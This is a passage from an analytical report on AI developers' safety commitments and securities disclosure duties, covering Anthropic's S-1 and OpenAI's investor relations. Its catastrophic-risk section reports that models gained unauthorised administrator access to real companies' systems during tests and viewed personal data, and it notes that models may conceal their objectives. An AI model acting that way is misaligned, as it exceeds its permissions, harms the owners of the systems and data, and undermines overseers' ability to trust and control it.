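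Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment existed, not how good it was, so a company could earn points for a clear danger threshold that was far too high. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall. Google DeepMind is well ahead of Meta in other rankings, which also count safety research and published test results.

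Some companies had already weakened their commitments by the time of the study. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind had treated AI research moving at about twice its 2020–2024 rate as a sign of danger, but it replaced that measurable threshold with a vaguer comparison to "historical rates". Neither company clearly justified its changes. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with Anthropic's rewrite, which the company explained publicly at length.

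Anthropic's scores are out of date because they are for version 2.2 of its framework, which has since been rewritten. Anthropic shared the top score, 50%, for its commitment to halt development if safeguards fell short, and it would probably score lower on this now. It might score higher on board oversight, because the board must now approve some Risk Reports. The board's safety and risk committee would count toward that score only if the framework described it.

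### Laws that make changes public

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. When a developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore prohibits undisclosed material changes but still lets a company weaken its framework.

A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The amount is tiny for the largest companies; Anthropic took in about that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The public explanation may deter a company more than the fine does.

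New York's RAISE Act also requires frontier developers to publish their frameworks. The act was due to take effect at the start of 2027, so developers did not yet have to comply in December 2026.

Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, and any amended version must still meet them. Signatories must also submit changes to the AI Office, but they do not necessarily have to make them public.

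These laws may not cover a company's most ambitious commitments. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with legal requirements in separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework that it published in December 2025. If only that document counts as its framework under SB 53, Anthropic could rewrite the voluntary policy without triggering the 30-day rule. It published and explained the February rewrite anyway. A less open company could keep its legal framework modest and change its voluntary commitments whenever it liked.

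### The statements on slowing down

In September 2026, the heads of the main AI developers made public statements that would imply a much larger change of strategy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves frontier AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right," and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the direction but said the details still needed work.

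The firm commitments were much narrower, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. As a first step, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised the same. Both companies announced such arrangements within about two months. An outsider can check whether evaluators have access, but not whether a company has followed a call for a slower pace that sets no speed limit or starting date.

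The statements on pace did not bind the companies. Musk said he agreed but promised nothing. Hassabis runs one part of Alphabet and cannot commit the whole company. Amodei and Altman can direct their own staff, but both described a problem that no single company can solve. Amodei also wrote that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down, and that a wider global agreement is unlikely.

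Rosenbacke and colleagues mention no board vote at any of the companies. The law did not require one, since a chief executive may call for industry-wide restraint without asking the directors. But a decision to slow down could leave expensive compute idle and delay the revenue needed to pay for it, so it would easily pass the share test. Directors should approve such a plan before a chief executive promises it, because withdrawing it later would also break a public commitment.

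Anthropic's S-1, published the following month, gives investors a better idea of what the company intends. Mowshowitz concludes from it that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. He also reads the core business plan as using AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

This is consistent with Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down, and with the February rewrite, which had already made most of Anthropic's promises to delay depend on competitors. But someone who read only the September headlines could easily have expected Anthropic to slow down by itself. Investors should give the S-1 more weight, because a company can face legal claims if its registration statement misleads them.

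## When a listed company must disclose a change of strategy

American law does not generally require a listed company to announce a change of strategy when it makes one. The company must publish certain facts at certain times, and it must not mislead investors when it speaks. Most of these duties cover only "material" facts, so what investors learn depends largely on what counts as material.

### What makes a change material

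The Supreme Court defined materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about facts missing from a document that asked shareholders to approve a deal. A missing fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote, meaning that it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. The Court rejected a looser test covering any fact a shareholder *might* find important, because companies would respond by burying shareholders in trivia.

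*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) extended the definition of materiality to decisions to buy or sell shares. Basic had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks when it was. Because such talks can fail, the Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its likely size. A merger can transform a small company, so even early talks may be material.

The same weighing applies when a company might close a product. Suppose an AI company has annual revenue of $40 billion and a compute bill of $30 billion. Its video generator earns 2% of the revenue, or $800 million, and uses 15% of the compute, or $4.5 billion. Executives think there is a 40% chance they will close it this year.

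| Measure | If the product closes | Weighted by the 40% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost | $800 million (2% of revenue) | $320 million (0.8%) |
| Compute freed | $4.5 billion (15% of the compute bill) | $1.8 billion (6%) |
| Net change in revenue if the freed compute earns as much as the rest | About +$6.1 billion (15% of revenue) | About +$2.4 billion (6%) |

In the last row, the company's other products earn $39.2 billion from 85% of the compute, or about $461 million per percentage point. At that rate, another 15 points would earn $6.9 billion, but the company would lose the $800 million that the video generator earns.

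The company could gain a lot from the closure if customers want what the freed chips can produce. If they don't, and the company cannot cancel its compute contracts, it loses the $800 million and saves little. Revenue figures alone would show only a small loss, so an investor would also need to know about the compute to tell which outcome is more likely.

Under *Basic*, a court would judge materiality on all the facts rather than by multiplying an event's probability by its magnitude. SEC staff guidance from 1999 also warns companies against treating everything below 5% as immaterial. A small sum can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, or if it concerns a part of the business that management has called important. Closing a minor video product could therefore be material if executives had spent a year telling investors that video was the company's future.

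Not every strategy change is material. OpenAI broke a public promise when it shelved its adult chatbot, but a reasonable investor might not have considered the decision important, because the product had never earned any money.

### What the regular reports must contain

Listed companies file an annual report and three quarterly ones. Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what these and other filings must contain, has four items that relate to strategy.

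Item 101 covers the description of the business. Since 2020, it has listed material changes to a "previously disclosed business strategy" among the developments a company should report. It does not require a company to disclose its strategy, so a company that describes its plans vaguely has less to correct later. The item applies to annual reports and registration statements but not to quarterly reports.

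Item 105 requires a company to discuss the main risks that make investing in it speculative. The company must update this discussion in its quarterly reports if the risks have changed materially.

**Item 303** requires management to explain the company's results and finances. Management must discuss material cash commitments, as well as known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue, profit or cash. "Reasonably likely" is a lower bar than "more likely than not", so a 40% chance of closing an important product could meet it. Item 303 also applies to quarterly reports, so it is the rule most likely to make a company disclose a strategy change during the year. But the required disclosure covers financial effects, so a company could report that it was moving spending away from video without explaining who decided that or why.

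Anthropic's first amended S-1, filed on 2 November 2026, shows what such a discussion can reveal. Rijo reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. It added that short-term compute costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Investors could see from this that a board that avoids long contracts so it can change strategy later may have to pay much more for compute in the meantime.

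The amendment also gave the total for purchase commitments and leases, $895.4 billion, which the October version had left blank. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), which drew on the October version, put computing commitments at $750 billion. New deals may explain part of the difference, since the commitment to Google alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion.

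Item 407 requires a company to describe the board's role in overseeing risk, usually in the proxy statement. The description covers committees and lines of reporting. It does not have to include what directors were told about a particular decision or how they voted on it, as with Google's decision to drop its weapons pledge.

### Events that require a faster report

A company must announce some events on Form 8-K, normally within four business days, instead of waiting for its next regular report. The form has items for events such as bankruptcies, changes of auditor and the departure of top executives, but no item for a change of strategy.

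OpenAI is private and files no 8-Ks. If it had been listed in 2026, few of its strategy changes would clearly have required one.

| Decision | What could have required an 8-K |
|---|---|
| Closing Sora | Material closure costs, such as severance pay, or the end of a material signed agreement with Disney |
| The turn to coding and business customers | Nothing |
| A smaller spending plan for compute | Nothing for the plan itself; possibly the cancellation of a material contract |
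| Brad Lightcap's move from chief operating officer to special projects | The change of post, because the form covers a company's principal operating officer |
| Denise Dresser's departure as chief revenue officer | The departure, but only if Dresser was among the highest-paid executives named in the proxy statement |
| Revenue as the guiding measure | Nothing |

The form also covers only some of the commitments that lock in a strategy. A company must report a material contract made outside the ordinary course of business, but buying compute is ordinary business for an AI developer. A compute contract is therefore exempt unless the company substantially depends on it. The company would probably have to report a ten-year agreement with a main supplier, though if it has several suppliers, it could argue that it does not depend on any one of them.

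A company may also have to file an 8-K when it concludes that something it owns has lost value and must be written off. If it reaches that conclusion while preparing its accounts, it can disclose the write-off in its next regular report instead.

Investors may therefore first learn of a strategy change through the disclosure of a contract, a resignation or a write-off, with no explanation of the decision behind it. Suppose a company files its first-quarter report in mid-May and changes direction a week later. If nothing on the 8-K list happens, it can usually wait to disclose the change until its second-quarter report in mid-August. By then it may have moved thousands of staff and signed new contracts.

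Nasdaq's rules require listed companies to disclose promptly any material information that would reasonably be expected to affect the value of their shares. A company may withhold the information if it can keep it confidential and publicity would harm its legitimate plans. Many strategy changes meet both conditions. Nasdaq enforces the rule itself, and courts have generally not let investors sue over a breach.

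The disclosure gap could grow if companies report less often. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in September 2025 that the agency would propose letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter, and in January 2026 he invited comments on simplifying Regulation S-K. Supporters argue that less frequent reporting would save money and reduce the pressure to meet quarterly targets, which are real benefits for many businesses. But a frontier AI company can change direction several times in six months, as OpenAI's record in 2026 shows. If the SEC allows half-yearly reporting, it could reasonably add an 8-K item for material changes to a previously disclosed strategy.

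### Telling some investors before others

Under Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"), if a senior executive gives material information to a fund manager or a stock analyst, the company must also publish it. It must publish at the same time if the disclosure was intentional, and promptly, usually within 24 hours, if it was unintentional. The rule stops a company from favouring part of the market but doesn't otherwise require it to disclose anything.

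Under Regulation FD, executives may still share information privately with their own staff, with lawyers, bankers and others who owe the company confidentiality, and with investors who agree to keep it secret. If an employee leaks a memo against the company's rules, the company has not broken the regulation, because the employee was not acting on its behalf. If OpenAI had been listed, the leak of Fidji Simo's remarks about "side quests" would probably not have obliged it to publish them.

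### Silence and half-truths

Investors can sue under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which bans fraud in buying and selling shares. They must show that the company made a materially false or misleading statement, that it acted knowingly or recklessly, and that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it.

The Supreme Court narrowed these suits in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored a high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016, a United Nations agency adopted limits on sulphur in ships' fuel that threatened demand for the oil, and Macquarie did not discuss the limits in its reports. In 2018, Macquarie announced a fall in its storage business, and its shares dropped about 41%. Investors argued that Item 303 had required Macquarie to warn them about the limits.

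The Court held unanimously that a "pure omission" cannot support a claim under the part of Rule 10b-5 at issue, even when a regulation required disclosure. A claim can still rest on a half-truth, which is a statement that is accurate but misleading without the omitted fact. The SEC can still punish a company that leaves out what Item 303 requires.

If an AI company that might close its video generator says nothing about the product, investors probably have no claim under Rule 10b-5. If its finance chief tells analysts that video is attracting record numbers of users while executives are preparing to shut the product down, the statement could be a half-truth. After *Macquarie*, executives who talk less about strategy run less risk of a lawsuit. The ruling is easy to defend on the rule's text, which mentions only statements, but it weakens the incentive to disclose bad news early.

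Risk factors can also be half-truths. In 2018, Google found a software flaw that had exposed private data from its social network, Google+. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that investors could sue, because a company can mislead them by warning that something could happen when it already has. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle.

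### Stricter liability for a registration statement

A company faces stricter liability for mistakes in an S-1 registration statement than in an annual report. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, the company is liable if, when the statement took effect, it contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that the rules required. Investors do not have to prove intent to deceive. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can defend themselves by showing that they investigated the facts with reasonable care, but the company cannot.

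*Macquarie* does not protect a company that omits required facts from an S-1, because section 11 expressly covers such omissions. The company can therefore owe damages for an omission that would be safe from a private lawsuit in a quarterly report.

The law caps what investors can recover based on the offering price, which was $83 a share for Anthropic. According to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading. An investor who bought at that price and sold at $60 after a misstatement came to light would lose about $37 a share but could claim no more than $23. The company could reduce that amount by proving that part of the fall had other causes. The cap for all 1.127 billion shares in the offering is about $93.5 billion, which investors could reach only if the shares became worthless.

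Under Section 11, a court judges Anthropic's registration statement by the facts on 18 November 2026, the day it took effect. A change of strategy in 2027 for reasons that arise that year wouldn't make the statement false, but the statement might have been misleading if executives had already planned the change by 18 November.

Forecasts get more protection than statements about the present. A 1995 law shields a listed company's forward-looking statements from private lawsuits if the company labels them and adds specific warnings, or if the plaintiff cannot prove that whoever made them knew they were false. The law does not cover initial public offerings. Courts also protect forecasts surrounded by specific warnings, but that protection is less certain. Neither protects a false statement about the present. "We expect video to grow" is a forecast, while "we have no plans to close our video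 product" is largely a statement of fact.

### How Anthropic described its strategy

These rules give a company selling shares for the first time good reason to promise little and warn of many risks. Risk factors took up about 30% of Anthropic's filing. They ran to 69,800 words, according to Mills, more than four times the 15,600 in Meta's first filing.

Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier AI. It also warned that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures. Together, these statements suggest that Anthropic must keep moving quickly to succeed, and that its safety measures may fall behind as a result.

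*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, a specialist team analyses each model for abilities that could help cyberattackers. Anthropic then decides case by case, and may delay the model, restrict access or keep it from general use. Investors therefore had notice that the company might give up revenue for safety. But the wording doesn't commit Anthropic to doing so, and neither a delay nor a quick release would contradict the filing. This limits what investors can learn from the filing about how the company will act under pressure.

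The strongest hint of a coming change appeared only in the November amendment. Rijo reports that, based on internal estimates, Anthropic "may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. This is one of the thresholds at which the policy's promises to delay become relevant. Crossing it could affect Anthropic's whole business, because the company's growth depends on releasing better models. The new sentence was therefore worth adding even though Anthropic had published the policy months earlier.

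Such updates will probably come more slowly after the listing. Anthropic had to keep its registration statement accurate until the sale, so it filed three amendments in just over three weeks. It now updates investors mainly through regular reports.

### What the prospectus says about forgone profit

Anthropic reminds buyers on the prospectus cover of its duties as a public benefit corporation, and some of the costs are already visible. Without the $2.0 billion charge for matching donations, the company would have made a third-quarter operating profit of about $1.4 billion instead of a loss. Anthropic has also pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, according to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026).

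Anthropic's dispute with the US government shows how a company can lose customers by holding to a principle. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War later designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however it ends, and that other customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

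Investors still can't tell from these examples whether the company would make larger sacrifices. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes if the public benefit "becomes costly". Experts also told Ortutay that the company has wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society.

A more practical disclosure would be a summary of an exercise that Sharma recommends to boards. Before a company approves a launch, its finance chief would calculate how a 90-day delay would affect compute bills, customer contracts, cash and executives' pay. The summary would help investors judge whether the company can afford to use its safeguards, and the company would not have to promise to delay any particular model.

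### How it treated catastrophic risk

In its S-1, Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan quotes several more specific warnings. Models may conceal their objectives, which makes it harder to measure whether they behave as intended. They also write a growing share of Anthropic's code and carry out some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to control it. The entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe.

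Some of the warnings concern events that have already happened. According to Mills, the filing disclosed that four Anthropic models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. The Alphabet ruling shows why a company would include such details, because warning only that its models might break into outside systems would have repeated Alphabet's mistake of presenting something that had already happened as a mere possibility.

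Mowshowitz considers the filing too muted. He says Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary engineering, and plays down how much it would give up for safety. In his view, the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus treats job losses and rogue AI agents as risks to Anthropic but leaves out the harm the company's products could do to everyone else. For example, it mentions people relying too much on AI only once and never mentions workers losing skills they no longer practise. Chakravorti, who runs a public register of 103 AI risks, wants the company to publish a separate Public Risk Statement.

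The usual reply is that risk factors serve a narrow legal purpose. Direct Message News notes that the warning appears because the law requires a company to tell buyers of its shares what could go wrong. Item 105 requires a company to explain what makes the investment risky, but not to assess the danger to society. A company that added such an assessment would give plaintiffs more statements to attack. Anthropic warns that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

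This reply answers Chakravorti's criticism of the S-1 fairly well, and a separate statement is a sensible workaround. Anthropic already has a place for one in its *2026 Public Benefit Report*, where president Daniela Amodei writes that the company owes the public "an honest accounting" of its work. The foreword gives examples such as the more than 33,000 serious software flaws that security workers found with Claude's help. A matching account of harms would make the report more useful. Chakravorti says that Anthropic's public benefit disclosures describe effort more than results.

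The reply works less well against Mowshowitz, because the legal form does not determine how strongly a company words a warning. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Under *Basic*, an outcome that bad would be important at a far lower probability. But materiality depends on what would affect a decision to buy, sell or vote. Human extinction would wipe out every investment, so the risk of it gives an investor little reason to choose another company's shares over Anthropic's. A smaller disaster, such as a cyberattack that leads governments to ban one company's models, would matter more to that choice.

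Mowshowitz's complaint about the cost of safety is the more important one for shareholders, because only the company can tell them how much revenue it would give up, and in what circumstances. They can read about the danger elsewhere, including in Amodei's own statements.

### Filings since the listing

Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, sold shares on 27 November, eight days after trading began. *SEC Form 4* (Rao, 2026), which senior executives must file within two business days of a trade, shows that he exercised options to buy 830,000 shares at $1.299 each and sold the same number for roughly $75 million, at average prices of about $90 and $92. He still owned about 2 million shares directly and held options on more than 11 million others.

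Executives sell shares for many reasons, including paying taxes and diversifying their savings, so the sale is weak evidence about Anthropic's strategy. A company can often keep a material change of strategy secret until its next report, but insider-trading law bars executives who know about the change from trading in the meantime, except under a plan they made before learning of it.

Anthropic's annual report for 2026 is due by the end of March 2027, and its first quarterly report as a listed company is due in mid-May. The annual report will be the first test of Item 101, because investors can compare it with the strategy disclosed in the S-1. They could check whether Anthropic has crossed the research threshold it called imminent, still relies on expensive short-term compute, or has delayed or restricted any model.

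### Hong Kong's inside-information rule

In Hong Kong, a listed company must disclose inside information as soon as reasonably practicable after its directors or officers learn of it in the course of their work. Inside information is specific, not generally known to the people who usually trade the shares, and likely to affect the share price materially. The rule applies to the Chinese AI developers Zhipu and MiniMax, which both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

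If MiniMax decided to close its video generator, Hailuo, and the news was likely to move its share price, it would have to announce the closure without waiting for its next set of accounts, even if no contract ended and no executive left. A tribunal can fine a company or a responsible director up to HK$8 million, about US$1 million, and investors who lost money may be able to claim compensation.

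The rule lets a company stay silent about an incomplete proposal or negotiation while it takes reasonable care to keep the matter confidential. This exception ends if the news leaks. After a leak, an American company can usually answer "no comment", which is equivalent to silence under *Basic*.

Hong Kong's approach suits companies that change direction between reports, but executives must judge quickly whether a decision will move the share price, and cautious ones may announce plans that they later drop. An 8-K item limited to changes in a previously disclosed strategy would close much of the gap in American disclosure rules with less guesswork, because executives could check the company's earlier statements to see what they had to correct.

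## What investors in private AI companies are told

OpenAI is private, so it does not file the reports that listed developers must publish in the United States or Hong Kong. Its investors learn what their contracts entitle them to and what executives choose to tell them. Two investors with the same kind of share can therefore know very different amounts about the company.

### How an investor gets information

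Large investors usually negotiate information rights when they buy shares. A typical contract gives any investor with a large enough stake the audited annual accounts, quarterly figures and the next year's budget. The budget is the most useful of these for following strategy, because a plan to move compute from video to coding may appear there before it happens. But these contracts usually don't require the company to warn investors when it departs from its budget, and they often let it withhold information from investors who compete with it.

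A board seat gives an investor earlier and fuller information, though directors owe their duties to the company, not to the fund that nominated them. The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors, so an investor cannot get a seat by buying more shares. The usual substitute for a seat is an observer, who attends meetings but cannot vote. Microsoft received an observer seat at OpenAI after the crisis of November 2023 and gave it up in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining the two companies' relationship.

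Investors can ask the most questions during a funding round, when the company wants their money, but executives who are trying to sell shares choose what to present. In April 2026, OpenAI told investors that it aimed to secure 30 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2030, according to The Irish Times. It also claimed that Anthropic would take until the end of 2027 to reach the 8 gigawatts that OpenAI had already secured. Investors cannot easily check a forecast about a rival, and even a correct one would not show that customers will pay for 30 gigawatts.

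Shareholders with no special rights can still request a Delaware company's records under section 220 of the state's corporation law if they have a proper purpose, such as valuing their shares or investigating wrongdoing. To investigate wrongdoing, they must also show a credible basis for suspecting it. A shareholder who merely disagreed with OpenAI's decision to close Sora would not qualify.

Delaware narrowed this right in 2025. The statute now lists what shareholders can normally see, including board minutes, the materials directors received for their decisions, and three years of annual accounts. To get anything else, such as emails, a shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential. If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent. Boeing's shareholders obtained more than 44,100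 documents under the old law and would probably get far fewer today.

Employees often learn less about the finances than any large investor. Staff who hold only unexercised options are not yet shareholders, so they have no rights under section 220, and many startups ask staff to waive those rights in their share agreements. A federal rule requires a private company that issues more than $10 million of shares or options to staff in a year to give them financial statements and a description of the risks. Even so, an engineer may know that a product is about to close but not how much cash the company has left.

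Rule 10b-5, a federal ban on securities fraud, protects investors in private companies as well as public ones. Elizabeth Holmes, who founded the blood-testing company Theranos, went to prison for defrauding its investors, although the company never went public. But the rule does not require a private company to answer investors' questions. It can refuse to discuss its compute contracts, for example, as long as what it does say is not misleading.

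### What OpenAI's backers said in April 2026

The Financial Times interviewed several OpenAI investors that month without naming them. An early backer asked why the company was "talking about enterprise and code" when ChatGPT had a billion users and was growing by 50% to 100% a year, and called OpenAI "deeply unfocused". Another investor said the TBPN purchase "irks me". An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic said buying into OpenAI's latest round made sense only if the company later listed at $1.2 trillion or more. But the major investor who welcomed the narrower focus argued that no company can compete "on 30 different fronts".

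Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, replied that it "defies the facts" to suggest investors did not support the strategy. She pointed out that OpenAI had just raised $122 billion, the largest private funding round in history, and that investors had wanted to buy more shares than the company offered.

A few anonymous interviews can show that some backers had doubts and what those doubts were, but not how common they were among the more than 25 institutions in the round. Unhappy investors may be more willing to talk to a journalist, and an investor who also owns Anthropic shares may not be neutral. The early backer and the major investor wanted opposite things, so executives could not have satisfied both.

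Friar's evidence is stronger in one way, because the investors risked their own money. But the round closed in March, the same month Fidji Simo told staff to drop side quests, so many of them had probably committed before they could judge the new strategy. Amazon and NVIDIA, which are also suppliers, accounted for $80 billion of the $122 billion and may have had reasons to invest that other shareholders do not share.

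### Disney's lapsed investment

In December 2025, Disney and OpenAI announced a three-year licence that would let Sora users make videos with more than 200 Disney characters. Disney also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to receive warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later. The deal depended on final contracts, board approval and the usual closing conditions. Disney's investment lapsed when OpenAI closed Sora in March 2026.

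Neither company has said publicly when OpenAI told Disney about the closure. The Wall Street Journal reported the plan shortly before OpenAI announced it, so unless OpenAI had warned Disney privately, Disney would have learned about it from the newspaper. Disney's planned $1 billion stake would not have given it much influence over the decision, since it would have been about 0.12% of the company at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation.

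Disney's best protection was that it had not yet paid. If the investment had closed first, Disney would have owned shares in a company that no longer offered the product for which Disney had licensed its characters. Shareholders cannot demand a refund just because a company discontinues a product.

A partner in that position could sue for breach of contract if the licence required OpenAI to keep Sora running for a minimum period, or for fraud if executives had promised to support Sora after deciding to close it. A partner whose deal was unfinished has fewer options. Delaware courts can award damages against a company that promised to negotiate in good faith and then backed out in bad faith, but closing an expensive product to save compute is an ordinary business reason for ending talks. Partners do better to negotiate protection in advance, such as a notice period, a payment if the product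 closes, or a right to sell their shares back.

### What listed backers disclose

Several shareholders of OpenAI and Anthropic are listed companies that must report on their own investments. Outsiders can use those reports to estimate facts that the developers keep private.

Microsoft uses the equity method for OpenAI, which means that it includes its share of OpenAI's profit or loss in its own results. Microsoft reported that OpenAI's losses reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter from July to September 2025. If Microsoft's share was about 27%, OpenAI lost roughly this much in three months:

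$3.1 billion / 0.27 ≈ $11.5 billion

The estimate is rough because the $3.1 billion is an after-tax figure and Microsoft's stake changed in the reorganisation that October. In the next quarter, OpenAI added $7.6 billion to Microsoft's net income because of the reorganisation, though OpenAI was still unprofitable.

In January 2026, Microsoft disclosed that about 45% of its $625 billion in unfulfilled commercial contracts, or some $281 billion, came from OpenAI. OpenAI's other investors could see from this how much the company had promised to buy from one supplier, and Microsoft's shareholders could see how much they depended on a private company's ability to pay.

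Amazon and SoftBank record changes in the value of their stakes. Amazon reported a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on Anthropic for the third quarter of 2025, and SoftBank gained about ¥2.2 trillion on OpenAI in the six months to September 2025. These gains mostly follow the prices investors pay in new funding rounds, so readers can learn little from them about how Anthropic or OpenAI spends its money.

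Leaks can be more informative. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, June 2026) published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, including a loss of about $38.5 billion. Because that loss exceeds the company's $34 billion in total spending, it must include other accounting charges. OpenAI's cash burn, the amount by which cash going out exceeded cash coming in, was only $8 billion that year, according to *OpenAI烧钱速度失控？* (2026) from 金融界, a Chinese financial news site. An investor who saw only the loss could badly misjudge how long OpenAI's money would last.

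### What Anthropic's exhibits made public

A company that lists its shares must publish its important contracts, including ones it signed while private. Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to the S-1 it published in October 2026. According to Rijo, the exhibits show that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets and that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%.

Google's terms matter more for strategy because Anthropic could lose funding as well as sales if it delayed a model for safety reasons and missed a target as a result. The cap on Amazon's stake in Anthropic does not reduce Amazon's leverage as a supplier.

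The exhibits also include an agreement with the chip company Broadcom, which will accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash for chip rent. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. If $1 billion of notes stayed outstanding for five years, Anthropic would owe about $1.56 billion:

$1 billion × (1 + 0.09/4)^20 ≈ $1.56 billion

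This agreement took effect on 31 March 2026. In April, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the company would take a "disciplined approach to scaling infrastructure", according to The Irish Times. Borrowing to pay for chips can be disciplined, but nobody could have inferred the agreement's terms from his remark. The terms became public almost seven months after the agreement took effect.

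Anthropic blacked out parts of the contracts: Google's revenue targets, the capacity amounts that unlock Amazon's money, and several prices. SEC rules let a company omit contract terms that are confidential and not material. A target that controls $30 billion seems material, though publishing the exact number could help competitors. Shareholders know the target exists but not how close Anthropic is to missing it.

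### Whether investors discipline strategy by withholding money

Investors who cannot replace a company's directors can still refuse to buy more shares. This restrains the company's strategy only if the company needs their money and they know enough to judge its plans. They must also be willing to refuse, no less demanding investor can be ready to take their place, and executives must respond by changing the strategy. OpenAI's fundraising in late 2026 is a good test of these conditions.

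On 1 December, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure was 80% higher than the roughly $25 billion OpenAI had forecast in February. Many outlets repeated the story, but they relied on the same anonymous sources. The Financial Times provided some separate support. According to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026), it reported that OpenAI had given investors the same forecast.

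If OpenAI receives all of the $122 billion that investors committed in March, it could operate for some time without a new funding round, because its cash burn for 2026 and 2027 comes to $85 billion. The pressure to raise more money should increase later, since the company's July presentation projected a total burn of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030.

In September, OpenAI indicated to investors that its annualised revenue, usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, was approaching $70 billion. But documents it shared with its backers put the figure at close to $50 billion at the end of that month, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*.

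KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters report, cites an anonymous source who attributed the higher earlier figure mainly to an attempt to match Anthropic's accounting. Anthropic's revenue includes sales through cloud partners such as Amazon, which receive about 16% of each sale. OpenAI's revenue excludes such sales. On that account, the higher figure reflected a different accounting method, and investors needed to know which method they were looking at. Dina gives OpenAI's actual third-quarter revenue as $10 billion, an average rate of $40 billion a year.

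The confusion also affected people who owned no OpenAI shares. Wheatley (2026) reported in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* that listed AI stocks fell when the lower revenue figure came out. Landymore (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* that by December, OpenAI's own investors were frustrated by how little they could see of its finances.

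Some investors held back. In September, OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. The first report that it had lowered its target to $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, came on 30 October (EconoTimes, *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, 2026). A week later, Reuters reported the first $11 billion of funding (*OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, 2026). By December, OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. One financial adviser said that no wealthy client wanted to take part and that existing investors had needed "lots of arm twisting" (Faisal, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, 2026).

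| Date in 2026 | What the press reported | Reported by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Annualised revenue of almost $50 billion, after an earlier indication of nearly $70 billion | Financial Times, then Reuters | Documents shared with backers; one anonymous source |
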